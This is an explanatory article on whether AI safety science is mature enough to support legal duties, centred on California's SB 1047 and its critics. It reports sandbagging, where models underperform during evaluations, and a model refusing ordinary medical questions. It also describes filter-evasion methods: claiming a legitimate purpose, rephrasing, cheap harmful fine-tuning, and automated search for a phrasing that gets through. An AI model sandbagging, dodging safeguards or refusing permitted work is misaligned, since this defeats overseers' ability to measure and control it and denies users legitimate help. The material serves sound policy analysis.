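# The argument that AI safety science is too immature to write into law

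## Legal duties and the tests they rely on

The argument that AI safety science is too immature to write into law concerns the regulation of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Its proponents hold that a law cannot yet require developers to show that their models are safe, because the tests and safeguards such a law would rely on do not exist or do not work well enough. Some of them would have lawmakers wait, and others would only require companies to publish what they do. Some critics accept the premise but conclude that the rules for a product should be stricter if nobody can show that it is safe.

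Two California bills come up throughout the dispute. SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents to the state.

The argument's strength depends on what a law demands. A duty to report a stolen model requires far less science than a duty to prove that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon.

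### Evaluations and mitigations

Developers or outside bodies run evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, to judge the model's risk. One example, for biological misuse, is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, in text and images, about troubleshooting complex virology laboratory procedures. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

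A score like that shows that a model has knowledge a weapon-maker would find useful, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge. To test this, researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as the internet.

A mitigation is a measure meant to lower a model's risk, such as refusal training, monitoring, access limits or security against theft. Anthropic, for instance, fitted its model Claude Fable 5 with a biology and chemistry classifier, a filter aimed at content that could help a malicious actor. Filters can block harmless requests and let harmful ones through. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that the model refused to diagnose standard inherited metabolic diseases and to answer medical-school questions on anatomy and physiology, although the researchers could not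 tell from outside whether the classifier was the cause. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, cites researchers who got past filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms.

Developers use evaluation results to decide which mitigations to apply. *BioTIER* (2026) reports that Anthropic applied a stronger set of safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8 after concluding that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged the model to be below its next threshold, which concerns help to experts and novel weapons. Findings are often less definite. Bengio and colleagues recount that when Anthropic released the earlier Claude Opus 4 with heightened safeguards, its tests had produced no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the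 relevant threshold, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. A company acting voluntarily can respond to such doubt by adding a safeguard, but legislators have to decide how much doubt the law will allow and who bears the consequences if the safeguard fails.

### Five kinds of duty

Lawmakers can choose among at least five kinds of duty. A developer may have to certify that a danger is absent, give reasonable assurance of safety, take reasonable care, disclose its practices, or report incidents, listed here from the duty that requires the most science to the one that requires the least. Certification, assurance and care are substantive duties, which require the developer to reach some level of safety. Disclosure and incident reporting oblige it only to hand over information.

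To certify that a danger is absent, a developer must know the upper limit of what its model can do, whoever uses it and however it is later modified. An early text of SB 1047 included a softened version of this duty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that a developer would have had to either certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability or adopt a list of safeguards. A model that succeeds at a test once has shown that it has the capability, but failure shows that the capability is missing only if the test would have found it. Bengio and colleagues point to experiments in which models performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging.

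Reasonable assurance allows some doubt. But the developer must know enough about how likely the model is to cause or enable the harm, with its safeguards in place, to be highly confident that the risk is acceptable. That takes evidence about the model's capabilities and how often the safeguards fail, and a defensible way of combining the two. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 also required the developer's own safety plan to identify specific tests that would be sufficient to provide the assurance, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The immaturity argument is strongest against this requirement. Operators in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but computer scientists, as Bengio and colleagues put it, cannot yet provide "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system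 will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

A duty of reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. To comply, the developer must know which risks a sensible company would foresee and which precautions it would take in the circumstances. The developer does not have to know that the model is safe, and it can meet the duty even if harm follows. Immature science makes this duty vaguer because there is less agreed practice to compare a company with, but it does not make compliance impossible.

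To meet a disclosure duty, a developer has to know which tests it runs, what results would make it act, and who makes the decision. It can comply by truthfully publishing its safety framework, a written plan for testing for and managing severe risks, even if that plan is poor. By Bengio and colleagues' count, twelve companies published or updated such plans in 2025, most of them without being legally required to. Weak science doesn't make compliance harder, but it limits what readers can learn from the disclosure, because a regulator can learn no more about real-world risk from an uninformative test score than the developer can.

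A developer can report an incident without predicting anything, but it must know that something has happened and recognize it as an event the law covers. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it. Its list of incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make the model work) and critical failures of technical controls. This duty still required some scientific judgment because, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an event counted only if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. A theft may be easy to recognize, but noticing that a model has behaved in a way no user requested depends on how well the developer monitors it, so a company with poor monitoring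 could have little to report.

### Where the two standards come from

Reasonable assurance has a settled meaning in auditing. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of US public companies, defines it in *AS 1000* (2024) as a high level of assurance that falls short of absolute. An auditor reaches it by collecting enough suitable evidence to reduce audit risk to an "appropriately low level". Audit risk is the risk of giving the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The definition contains no number, which weakens the suggestion that a developer cannot give reasonable assurance without a precise probability of disaster.

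However, auditors have two advantages over AI developers. They compare the accounts with a financial reporting framework that defines fair presentation, and they follow detailed standards on what counts as evidence. They also have a required response when they cannot gather enough evidence, which is to decline to give an opinion or withdraw from the engagement. A developer that did the same, under a law that made assurance a condition of release, would have to hold its model back until the evidence improved. Much of the disagreement about such a law is over whether that result is a flaw or the intended effect.

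Nuclear licensing uses the same phrase for a physical hazard. Under the federal rule, the eCFR's *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*, regulators may license a plant to operate only after finding reasonable assurance that it can do so without endangering public health and safety. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961) concerned a reactor whose design was not yet finished. The Atomic Energy Commission had given a company a provisional permit to build, but not operate, a fast-neutron breeder reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. Three labor unions opposed the permit, according to FindLaw's summary of the case. The Court ruled that the Commission could allow construction after finding reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run at the site without undue risk, and could leave the definitive safety finding until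 the company applied to operate it.

The nuclear licensing case gives some support to people who want substantive duties for AI, because it shows a regulator requiring safety of an unfinished technology in stages. The parallel is incomplete, since a reactor under construction is not yet running, whereas a developer can use a trained model inside the company long before any release. A federal agency makes the judgment in nuclear licensing, and an independent accountant makes it in an audit. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, the developer itself would have written the plan that provided the assurance, and it would not have needed a certificate from an accredited outside auditor until 2028.

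The duty of reasonable care comes from negligence, the part of civil law that makes people liable for injuries they carelessly cause. California's Civil Code, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis, holds people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The provision names no industry and prescribes no test, and courts usually apply it after someone has been hurt.

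Auditors work under both standards. The PCAOB requires them to act with reasonable care and diligence, and treats that care as part of how they obtain reasonable assurance. Care describes how someone does the work, while assurance is the level of confidence that the resulting evidence justifies. An AI developer might therefore take reasonable care, by running every test that its best competitors run, and still lack the evidence to give reasonable assurance of safety.

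### Weak evidence and weak methods

People who say that the science is immature may mean that there is little evidence that frontier models are dangerous, or that the methods for measuring and reducing danger are poor. These claims often appear together, but the first is a reason to doubt that a law is needed, while the second is a reason to doubt that developers could comply with one, even if everyone agreed that the danger was grave.

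Research on biological misuse shows that a sound method can produce weak evidence of danger. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a controlled trial in which novices attempted the main laboratory steps in producing a virus: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Of the 77 participants with access to AI, 4 completed all three (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). This result is only partly reassuring, because with nine successes in total, the data were compatible with anything from a quarter as many successes with AI to more than two and a half times as many. AI users who stayed to the end also did better at cell culture, with 79.7% succeeding against 62.5%, and the trial tested only models from mid-2025.

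By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Their mean score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. AI clearly helps novices answer hard questions about viruses, but its effect on what they can do at a laboratory bench is uncertain.

Some of that uncertainty comes from limits on what researchers may measure, so it is little help in judging whether the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of weapons development could breach national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the information about what states do with AI is also classified.

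Anyone who argues both that safety evaluations are unreliable and that their results are reassuring has to reconcile the two claims, because the less a test can detect, the less reassuring it is when it finds nothing. The claims are consistent if present tests are good enough to support a rough judgment that disaster is unlikely, but too imprecise to decide whether a company has broken the law. This position is narrower than saying that the science shows no danger, and easier to defend.

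Safety methods are more mature for some risks than for others. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the science of preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material as comparatively mature, with standardization and adoption among the main obstacles. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. The immaturity argument is weak for harms of this kind. In biology and chemistry, the report finds that developers distribute models that surpass PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. Mitigation is therefore at least as much of a problem as measurement in these fields. The report also lists, as a problem for future research, how to build evaluations that work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

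## February to July 2024: a duty to show that a model is safe

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature on February 7, 2024. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists eight amended versions by July 3. At first, the bill's central duty was for a developer to either rule out a dangerous capability or accept a set of safeguards. By July, the bill required every developer it covered to have a safety plan that gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

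### The bill as introduced

The February text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". These were models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or models that could be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that much computation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power. The bill therefore targeted models that, as far as its supporters knew, nobody had built yet.

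Before training such a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant that the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or might come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for modifications after training.

A model had a hazardous capability if people could use it to enable one of four kinds of harm: a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon causing mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage; the same amount of damage caused by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human; or a threat of comparable severity. The harm also had to be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This made the standard comparative, because a developer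 had to know what the same person could do with a search engine and a library. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to bring it out.

The developer had to make this judgment before training, when there was no model to test. The bill allowed it to rely on a comparison with another model instead. A new model qualified if it would score lower on all relevant benchmarks than a model that already had a positive safety determination, or than a non-covered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities". *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that only organizations training the most powerful models would have needed to make the case from scratch. They had no stronger model to compare theirs with.

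A developer that could not rule out danger could still train its model, but it had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol. The February text already required this protocol to give "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". The protocol also had to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The developer had to test the model after training. If it still could not rule out danger, it could release the model only with reasonable safeguards, and only if no unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

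The February bill applied its strictest standard to an exemption. A company that failed to meet that standard took on more duties, but it did not have to prove its model harmless before training or releasing it. The exemption required evidence about what the model could not do, and the additional duties required evidence about how well the safeguards worked.

The bill made some allowance for flawed tests. A determination was unreasonable if the developer ignored reasonably foreseeable weaknesses in its testing. A weakness counted as foreseeable if, by the time of release, it had been identified by another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute, the state's new regulator, or a testing body that either agency cited. A developer that relied on a test with a flaw nobody had yet found would have had a good defense.

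The regulator was to be the Frontier Model Division, an office within the state's Department of Technology. It would review developers' annual certifications, accredit outside bodies to check compliance, charge fees to cover its costs, and issue standards "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks". The bill set no deadline for the standards, and developers' duties would apply even if none had been issued. Rob Sherman of Meta later objected, in a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist".

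The state attorney general was responsible for enforcement and could seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. For a model that cost $100 million excluding labor, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, respectively. A court could also order the developer to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fines had no such condition, so the attorney general could have taken legal action over inadequate safety before anyone had been hurt (pre-harm enforcement).

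### From exclusion to assurance

The Senate's amendments reduced the consequences of a mistake but kept the standard in place. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, under the March 20 version, a developer that made a good-faith error in its determination would still comply with the law if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

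By April 16 the bill, now called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It had also replaced "shall" with "may", so developers no longer had to attempt the determination, but it kept the words "reasonably exclude". It expanded one testing requirement, so the protocol now had to address the possibility that someone would use the model itself to modify a model or create another one with hazardous capabilities. The Senate passed the bill on May 21, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

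The Assembly changed the standard in the June 5 text, which required a developer seeking the exemption to "provide reasonable assurance that a covered model does not have a hazardous capability" and that it would not come close to having one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

The new wording was easier to meet, though perhaps not by much. A developer could give assurance if it had strong grounds for believing that the model was not dangerous, whereas excluding the possibility meant dealing with every way the model might be dangerous. But the word "reasonably" had already somewhat weakened the older phrase, and the definition ruled out only the most extreme reading of the new one. It did not specify a level of confidence or what evidence would be enough.

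Two other changes on June 5 may have mattered as much. Safeguards now had to prevent only an unreasonable risk of critical harms, rather than the harms themselves, so a single disaster would not by itself show that the protocol had been inadequate. The legislature also dropped the benchmark test for covered models and added a requirement that the computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers can estimate that cost before training, when they can only guess at benchmark scores.

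The exemption survived for two more weeks. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the exemption put developers in a "perpetual catch-22", since they had to test a model to learn whether it qualified but could not train it until they knew. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model "before it exists". The Chamber was right about the testing problem but wrong to conclude that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether, because a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it met the bill's other duties.

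The committee proposed to fix this by abolishing the exemption, and Wiener agreed at a hearing on June 18. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The assurance now concerned the risk a model posed rather than what it could do, so a company could rely on its safeguards as well as on the model's limits. The amendments also excluded harms that a model enabled by giving out information that was already publicly accessible.

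The committee placed the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board drawn from industry, academia and the open-source community, and allowed it to revise the computing threshold from 2027. Developers now had to consider guidance from the division and from standards bodies, whereas the February text had required them to implement it. The July version banned commercial and public use of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Foley, another law firm, thought it unclear how this would affect companies that used models in-house.

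Supporters answered the charge that the duty was impossible by pointing to what companies had already promised. According to CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), Wiener told the committee that the large labs all said they were doing such safety evaluations or intended to. Wiener said the aim was to reduce risks, not eliminate them. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website supporting the bill, also states that many leading developers already did similar testing. Opponents at the hearing replied that model builders could not predict how people would misuse their products.

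The promises show that companies could run evaluations, but not that those evaluations would reveal enough to support the assurance the bill required.

### What a developer would have needed to know

None of the texts prescribed a specific test. To justify the assurance, a developer would have needed a threat model, a test that measures the relevant capability, a way to draw out the model's full ability, a forecast of what other people could add after release, and safeguards of known strength.

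A threat model describes who might cause a harm, what steps they would have to take, and which of those steps an AI model would make easier. The bill named the harms but left the developer to work out the steps. Researchers had at least begun this work in biology. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) divided the process into five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and gave participants tasks from each stage.

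That study, published a week before Wiener introduced the bill, tested 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned members of each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, its best model at the time. The experts assigned to GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale, the mean accuracy of answers was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Neither difference was statistically significant.

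Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, tested planning over a longer period. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams play malicious actors and plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Expert judges scored the plans for viability, and there was no statistically significant difference between the scores of teams with and without a model.

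Both studies made the comparison that SB 1047 required, between people with a model and people without one. But they measured written answers and plans, which reveal little about whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work. They were also small. A study that divides 50 experts into two groups can easily miss a modest improvement, so failing to find one is weak evidence that there is none. In the OpenAI study, the gain of nearly a point on a ten-point scale might be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm.

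Cyber evaluations were easier to score, because an attack on a test system either works or fails. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang collected 15 real, publicly known software flaws that some users might not yet have patched. They gave GPT-4 tools such as a web browser and a terminal. When given a public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 87% of them, while the other models they tested exploited none. Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7%.

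The gap between those two rates shows how much a result depends on what the tester supplies. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and in 2024 poor elicitation could make a capable model look harmless. Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from April 2024, included tests in which a model had to trigger a memory flaw in a small program. The best reported score on one group of these, the buffer overflow tests, was 0.05 out of 1. In June, Glazunov and Brand of Google's Project Zero gave models a debugger, a tool for reading code, a way to run scripts and several attempts, and the top score on the same tests rose to 1.00 (*Project Naptime*, 2024).

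A developer that relied on the April score would have judged the capability almost absent, two months before outsiders showed that it was present. Under the February text, this error might have been excusable because no one had yet identified the weakness, but the developer would still have misjudged the danger. The required safety margin was meant to cover such mistakes, but nobody had a method for calculating how large it should be.

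Modifications after release posed a similar but larger problem. The bill covered any change to a model's capabilities after training, including further training, new tools or data, and the removal of safeguards. Under the June amendments, the original developer remained responsible for a modified copy unless someone had retrained it with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote of guaranteeing safety within that limit, "It is not clear that this is possible". It cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), and OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on about 200,000. By those figures, a user could begin to alter a model's behavior with about one 65-millionth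 as much data as was used to train it originally.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in dangerous ways. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) had already shown that ten harmful examples were enough to undo the refusal training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than $0.20. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot screen fine-tuning requests, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers, so it would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe with its refusals removed.

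The best public evidence on the strength of safeguards in the spring of 2024 came from the UK AI Safety Institute. It reported in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) that all the models it had tested remained highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A developer relying on safeguards to comply with the bill would have needed evidence that they were strong.

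### What 300 clean tests would show

The rarer the failures, the more testing such evidence takes. Suppose a safeguard fails on a proportion p of harmful requests, and a developer tests it on n such requests, each chosen independently and representative of those the model will receive in use. The chance that the safeguard passes every test is (1 − p)^n. If it does pass them all, the highest failure rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, that value of p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

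If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, that supports the claim that its failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is good enough depends on how often people make harmful requests and what happens when one succeeds. At a 1% failure rate, 10,000 harmful requests would produce about 100 failures. SB 1047 didn't specify a tolerable failure rate or a confidence level, so a developer would have had to choose both and defend the choice afterwards.

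A bound of this kind was available only for simple questions, such as whether a model refuses, which software can test by sending the model three million prompts. Software cannot run three million studies with human participants like those of OpenAI and RAND.

Even there, the calculation assumes that requests are drawn at random, and a determined adversary does not choose them that way. Suppose that one phrasing in 10,000 gets past a filter. A developer that tries 300 phrasings at random has a 97% chance of seeing no failures. An attacker with a program that tries 30,000 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse it and share it, and the failure rate for anyone who has it may be close to 100%, even though the developer's figure of less than 1% was correct for random requests.

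It is also hard to make the tests independent. If a testing team writes 300 prompts by varying ten templates, it may learn little more than it would from ten tests. The bound also applies only to the system as tested. Users may later fine-tune the model, connect it to new tools or discover a type of attack unknown to the testers.

Developers can respond by hiring skilled people to attack the system. If the team fails after 1,000 hours, that is evidence that attackers with similar skills, tools and time would also fail. It is much weaker evidence about a larger group, or about the same group a year later with better methods. To convert the result into a probability of critical harm, developers must also make assumptions about how many capable attackers exist and how many of them could complete the other steps once the model had answered.

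A developer could avoid most of this by showing that its model was too weak to help much even with the safeguards removed. In early 2024 that was the easier argument to make, and the OpenAI and RAND results gave it some support. Ari Kagan, who testified for one of the bill's sponsors, told the June hearing that current models did not pose these risks but that the next generation might. The bill covered that next generation, and it would have required a developer to write the protocol, with its reasonable assurance, before training began.

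## Summer 2024: the objection that the methods do not exist

In July and August 2024, as SB 1047 moved toward a final vote in the Assembly, several opponents and one possible supporter argued that nobody yet knew how to do what the bill required. Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature rewrote its enforcement provisions, Representative Zoe Lofgren asked for further study, and a group of university researchers opposed the bill outright.

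### Who made the argument

Anthropic (2024) set out its position in a July 23 letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company saw a strong chance that AI systems would be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it thought private companies had too little incentive to manage the risk. But it objected to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It thought such enforcement might suit a mature industry but not AI safety, where best practices were still "the subject of original scientific research".

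Anthropic cited its own experience as evidence. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The policy was less than a year old and the first of its kind. Anthropic also told the committee that, after two launches, it had found the policy effective and the burden reasonable. The two statements are compatible, since a company can benefit from a plan while still working out what it means, but the second makes it harder to argue that nothing was ready for use.

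Lofgren, a San Jose representative and the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' science committee, made a broader objection in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee, 2024). She wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers had no standardized evaluations for confirming with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. She added that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist, from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.

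Lofgren also wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. This claim concerns the danger rather than the methods, and her own doubts about evaluations weaken it.

University researchers issued their statement in the same week. According to the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the signatories were faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses, and postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They criticized the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" and warned that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models, on which much academic research depends. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a page opposing the bill, quotes an academic open letter that is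 probably the same statement. By its count, 43 California academics, 21 from elsewhere and six people from industry signed.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes their view that methods for understanding and mitigating AI risks were "still in their infancy".

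The Assembly then amended the bill substantially, but Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated the objection on August 19, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge". They pointed to disagreement among researchers over the field's scope and definitions, and cited a statistical study by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which found that apparently sudden jumps in models' abilities can result from how researchers score them. The study shows how much results depend on the choice of measure. But if abilities grow smoothly, developers should find them easier to forecast, which helps the case for the bill.

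Neither lawmaker applied the argument to every part of the bill. Lofgren supported its whistleblower protections in both letters, and in the second she and Eshoo welcomed the new public reporting requirements.

### What Li, Ng and LeCun argued

Three of the bill's best-known scientific critics mostly made other arguments. Fei-Fei Li is a Stanford computer scientist who founded ImageNet, an influential collection of labeled images. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) objected to the bill's effects on developers, universities and open-source software. According to CalChamber's summary, Li warned that people would hesitate to build on an open model if its original developer might have to shut it down.

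Li came closest to the immaturity argument when she wrote that developers cannot predict every possible use of a model. Developers of any general-purpose tool face this limit, and better evaluations would only partly remove it. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not predictions of every use.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told Fortune (2024) that there were sensible proposals for regulating AI but that SB 1047 was not one of them. Context Fund also quotes Ng as saying that many people in AI saw little basis in reality for warnings of human extinction, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as advising policymakers to ignore "fringe AI doomers". These are doubts about the danger, so even excellent evaluations would give someone who shares them no reason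 to support the bill. Someone persuaded by Lofgren's point about standards might support it once the standards exist.

Some industry groups combined the two kinds of doubt. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organizations called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills independently. That finding has little bearing on whether a model could help a person build a weapon, which was one of the harms the bill addressed.

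### The argument in premises

None of the letters sets the argument out step by step. A fair reconstruction is:

1. A legislature should impose a duty only if developers can tell what would satisfy it and officials can tell whether developers have complied.
2. SB 1047 would require developers to give reasonable assurance that a covered model does not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
3. To give that assurance, a developer needs tests that would reveal a dangerous capability, or safeguards that it has good reason to think will hold.
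4. In 2024, developers had neither in a form reliable enough for the purpose.
5. Developers therefore could not tell what would satisfy the duty, and officials could not tell whether they had complied.
6. California should therefore not impose the duty yet.

The dispute about the science concerns premise 4. Premise 1 is a view about good lawmaking, and a person can reject it while agreeing with everything Lofgren wrote about evaluations. The conclusion does not extend to disclosure or incident reporting.

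The word "yet" in the conclusion suggests that the duty would be acceptable later. Lofgren asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study, but did not say what result would show the science was ready.

The objectors made four versions of the argument, which need different answers. They said that nobody could measure compliance, that nobody had shown that the safeguards worked, that early rules would lock in bad practice, and that vague standards would give officials arbitrary power.

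### Whether anyone could measure compliance

The "risk forecasting" in the researchers' phrase "risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment" means estimating how likely a harm is. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a related criticism of estimates of the chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. SB 1047 did not require developers to estimate that chance, but they did have to judge whether a risk of mass casualties or great damage was unreasonable, which depends partly on how likely the harm is.

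A capability assessment measures what a model can do. "Unscientific" is too strong a word for the best assessments published by mid-2024. The OpenAI and RAND studies, like the cyber tests of the same year, were small and covered only part of the danger, but other people could check and repeat their methods. Lofgren's more precise complaint is harder to answer, because the field had no agreed test for critical harms and no agreed pass mark.

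Wiener replied to Lofgren on August 11. He wrote that developers only had to test their largest models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and take reasonable steps if they found it, and that the leading companies had already promised as much to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. In September, current and former employees of AI companies signed a statement calling it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models can cause severe harms (quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI.

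These replies show that people who knew the work thought the tests worthwhile. However, Wiener was describing a lighter duty than the one in the bill at the time, which still required tests "sufficient" to provide reasonable assurance. If the bill had contained only the duty Wiener described, Lofgren's objection would have been much weaker.

Some opponents exaggerated in the other direction. In June, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) told legislators that the bill's exemption would make developers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. The bill expressly said that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the required level of confidence among the provisions that opponents misstated. Developers could therefore comply without proving that misuse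 was impossible, but they still had no agreed way to know when they had done enough.

The two sides also disagreed about NIST guidance. Wiener conceded that the agency had issued no final guidance, but pointed to a detailed draft from July on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi told the members of Congress that NIST guidance did exist and that the bill would not require anyone to follow it. Gandhi was vice president of political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill.

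Gandhi was right about the legal duty. By July the legislature had softened the provision Lofgren described, and the bill required developers only to consider guidance from standards bodies. Lofgren had the stronger argument on the science, because an agency can draft recommendations that developers measure a risk without giving them a reliable, standardized way to do it.

### Whether the safeguards worked

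If a test does find a dangerous capability, the developer needs a mitigation that works. Four months after Lofgren's letter, Elizabeth Kelly, who had no stake in the bill, described the problem more bluntly than Lofgren had. Kelly directed the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST responsible for guidance on advanced AI. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Is Hard to Steer With Science in Flux* (2024) quotes her as saying that policymakers could hardly recommend best practices for safeguards "when we don’t actually know which ones work". She also said that companies' protections could be easy to get around.

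Kelly's remarks are strong evidence for premise 4. They also weaken Wiener's reliance on future guidance, since her institute was one of the bodies that would have to write it. They do not show that every safeguard was equally doubtful. A company had better reason to trust ordinary limits on who could use a model than to trust refusal training, which outsiders were defeating with clever prompts.

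The eight members of Congress also wrote, in a passage that NetChoice and its allies quoted with approval, that developers would struggle to certify outcomes without undermining their users' rights, including privacy. A company has to monitor people to know how they use its model. This is a good objection to some safeguards, but it doesn't depend on how mature the science is. Better science might make the monitoring more accurate, but the conflict with privacy would remain.

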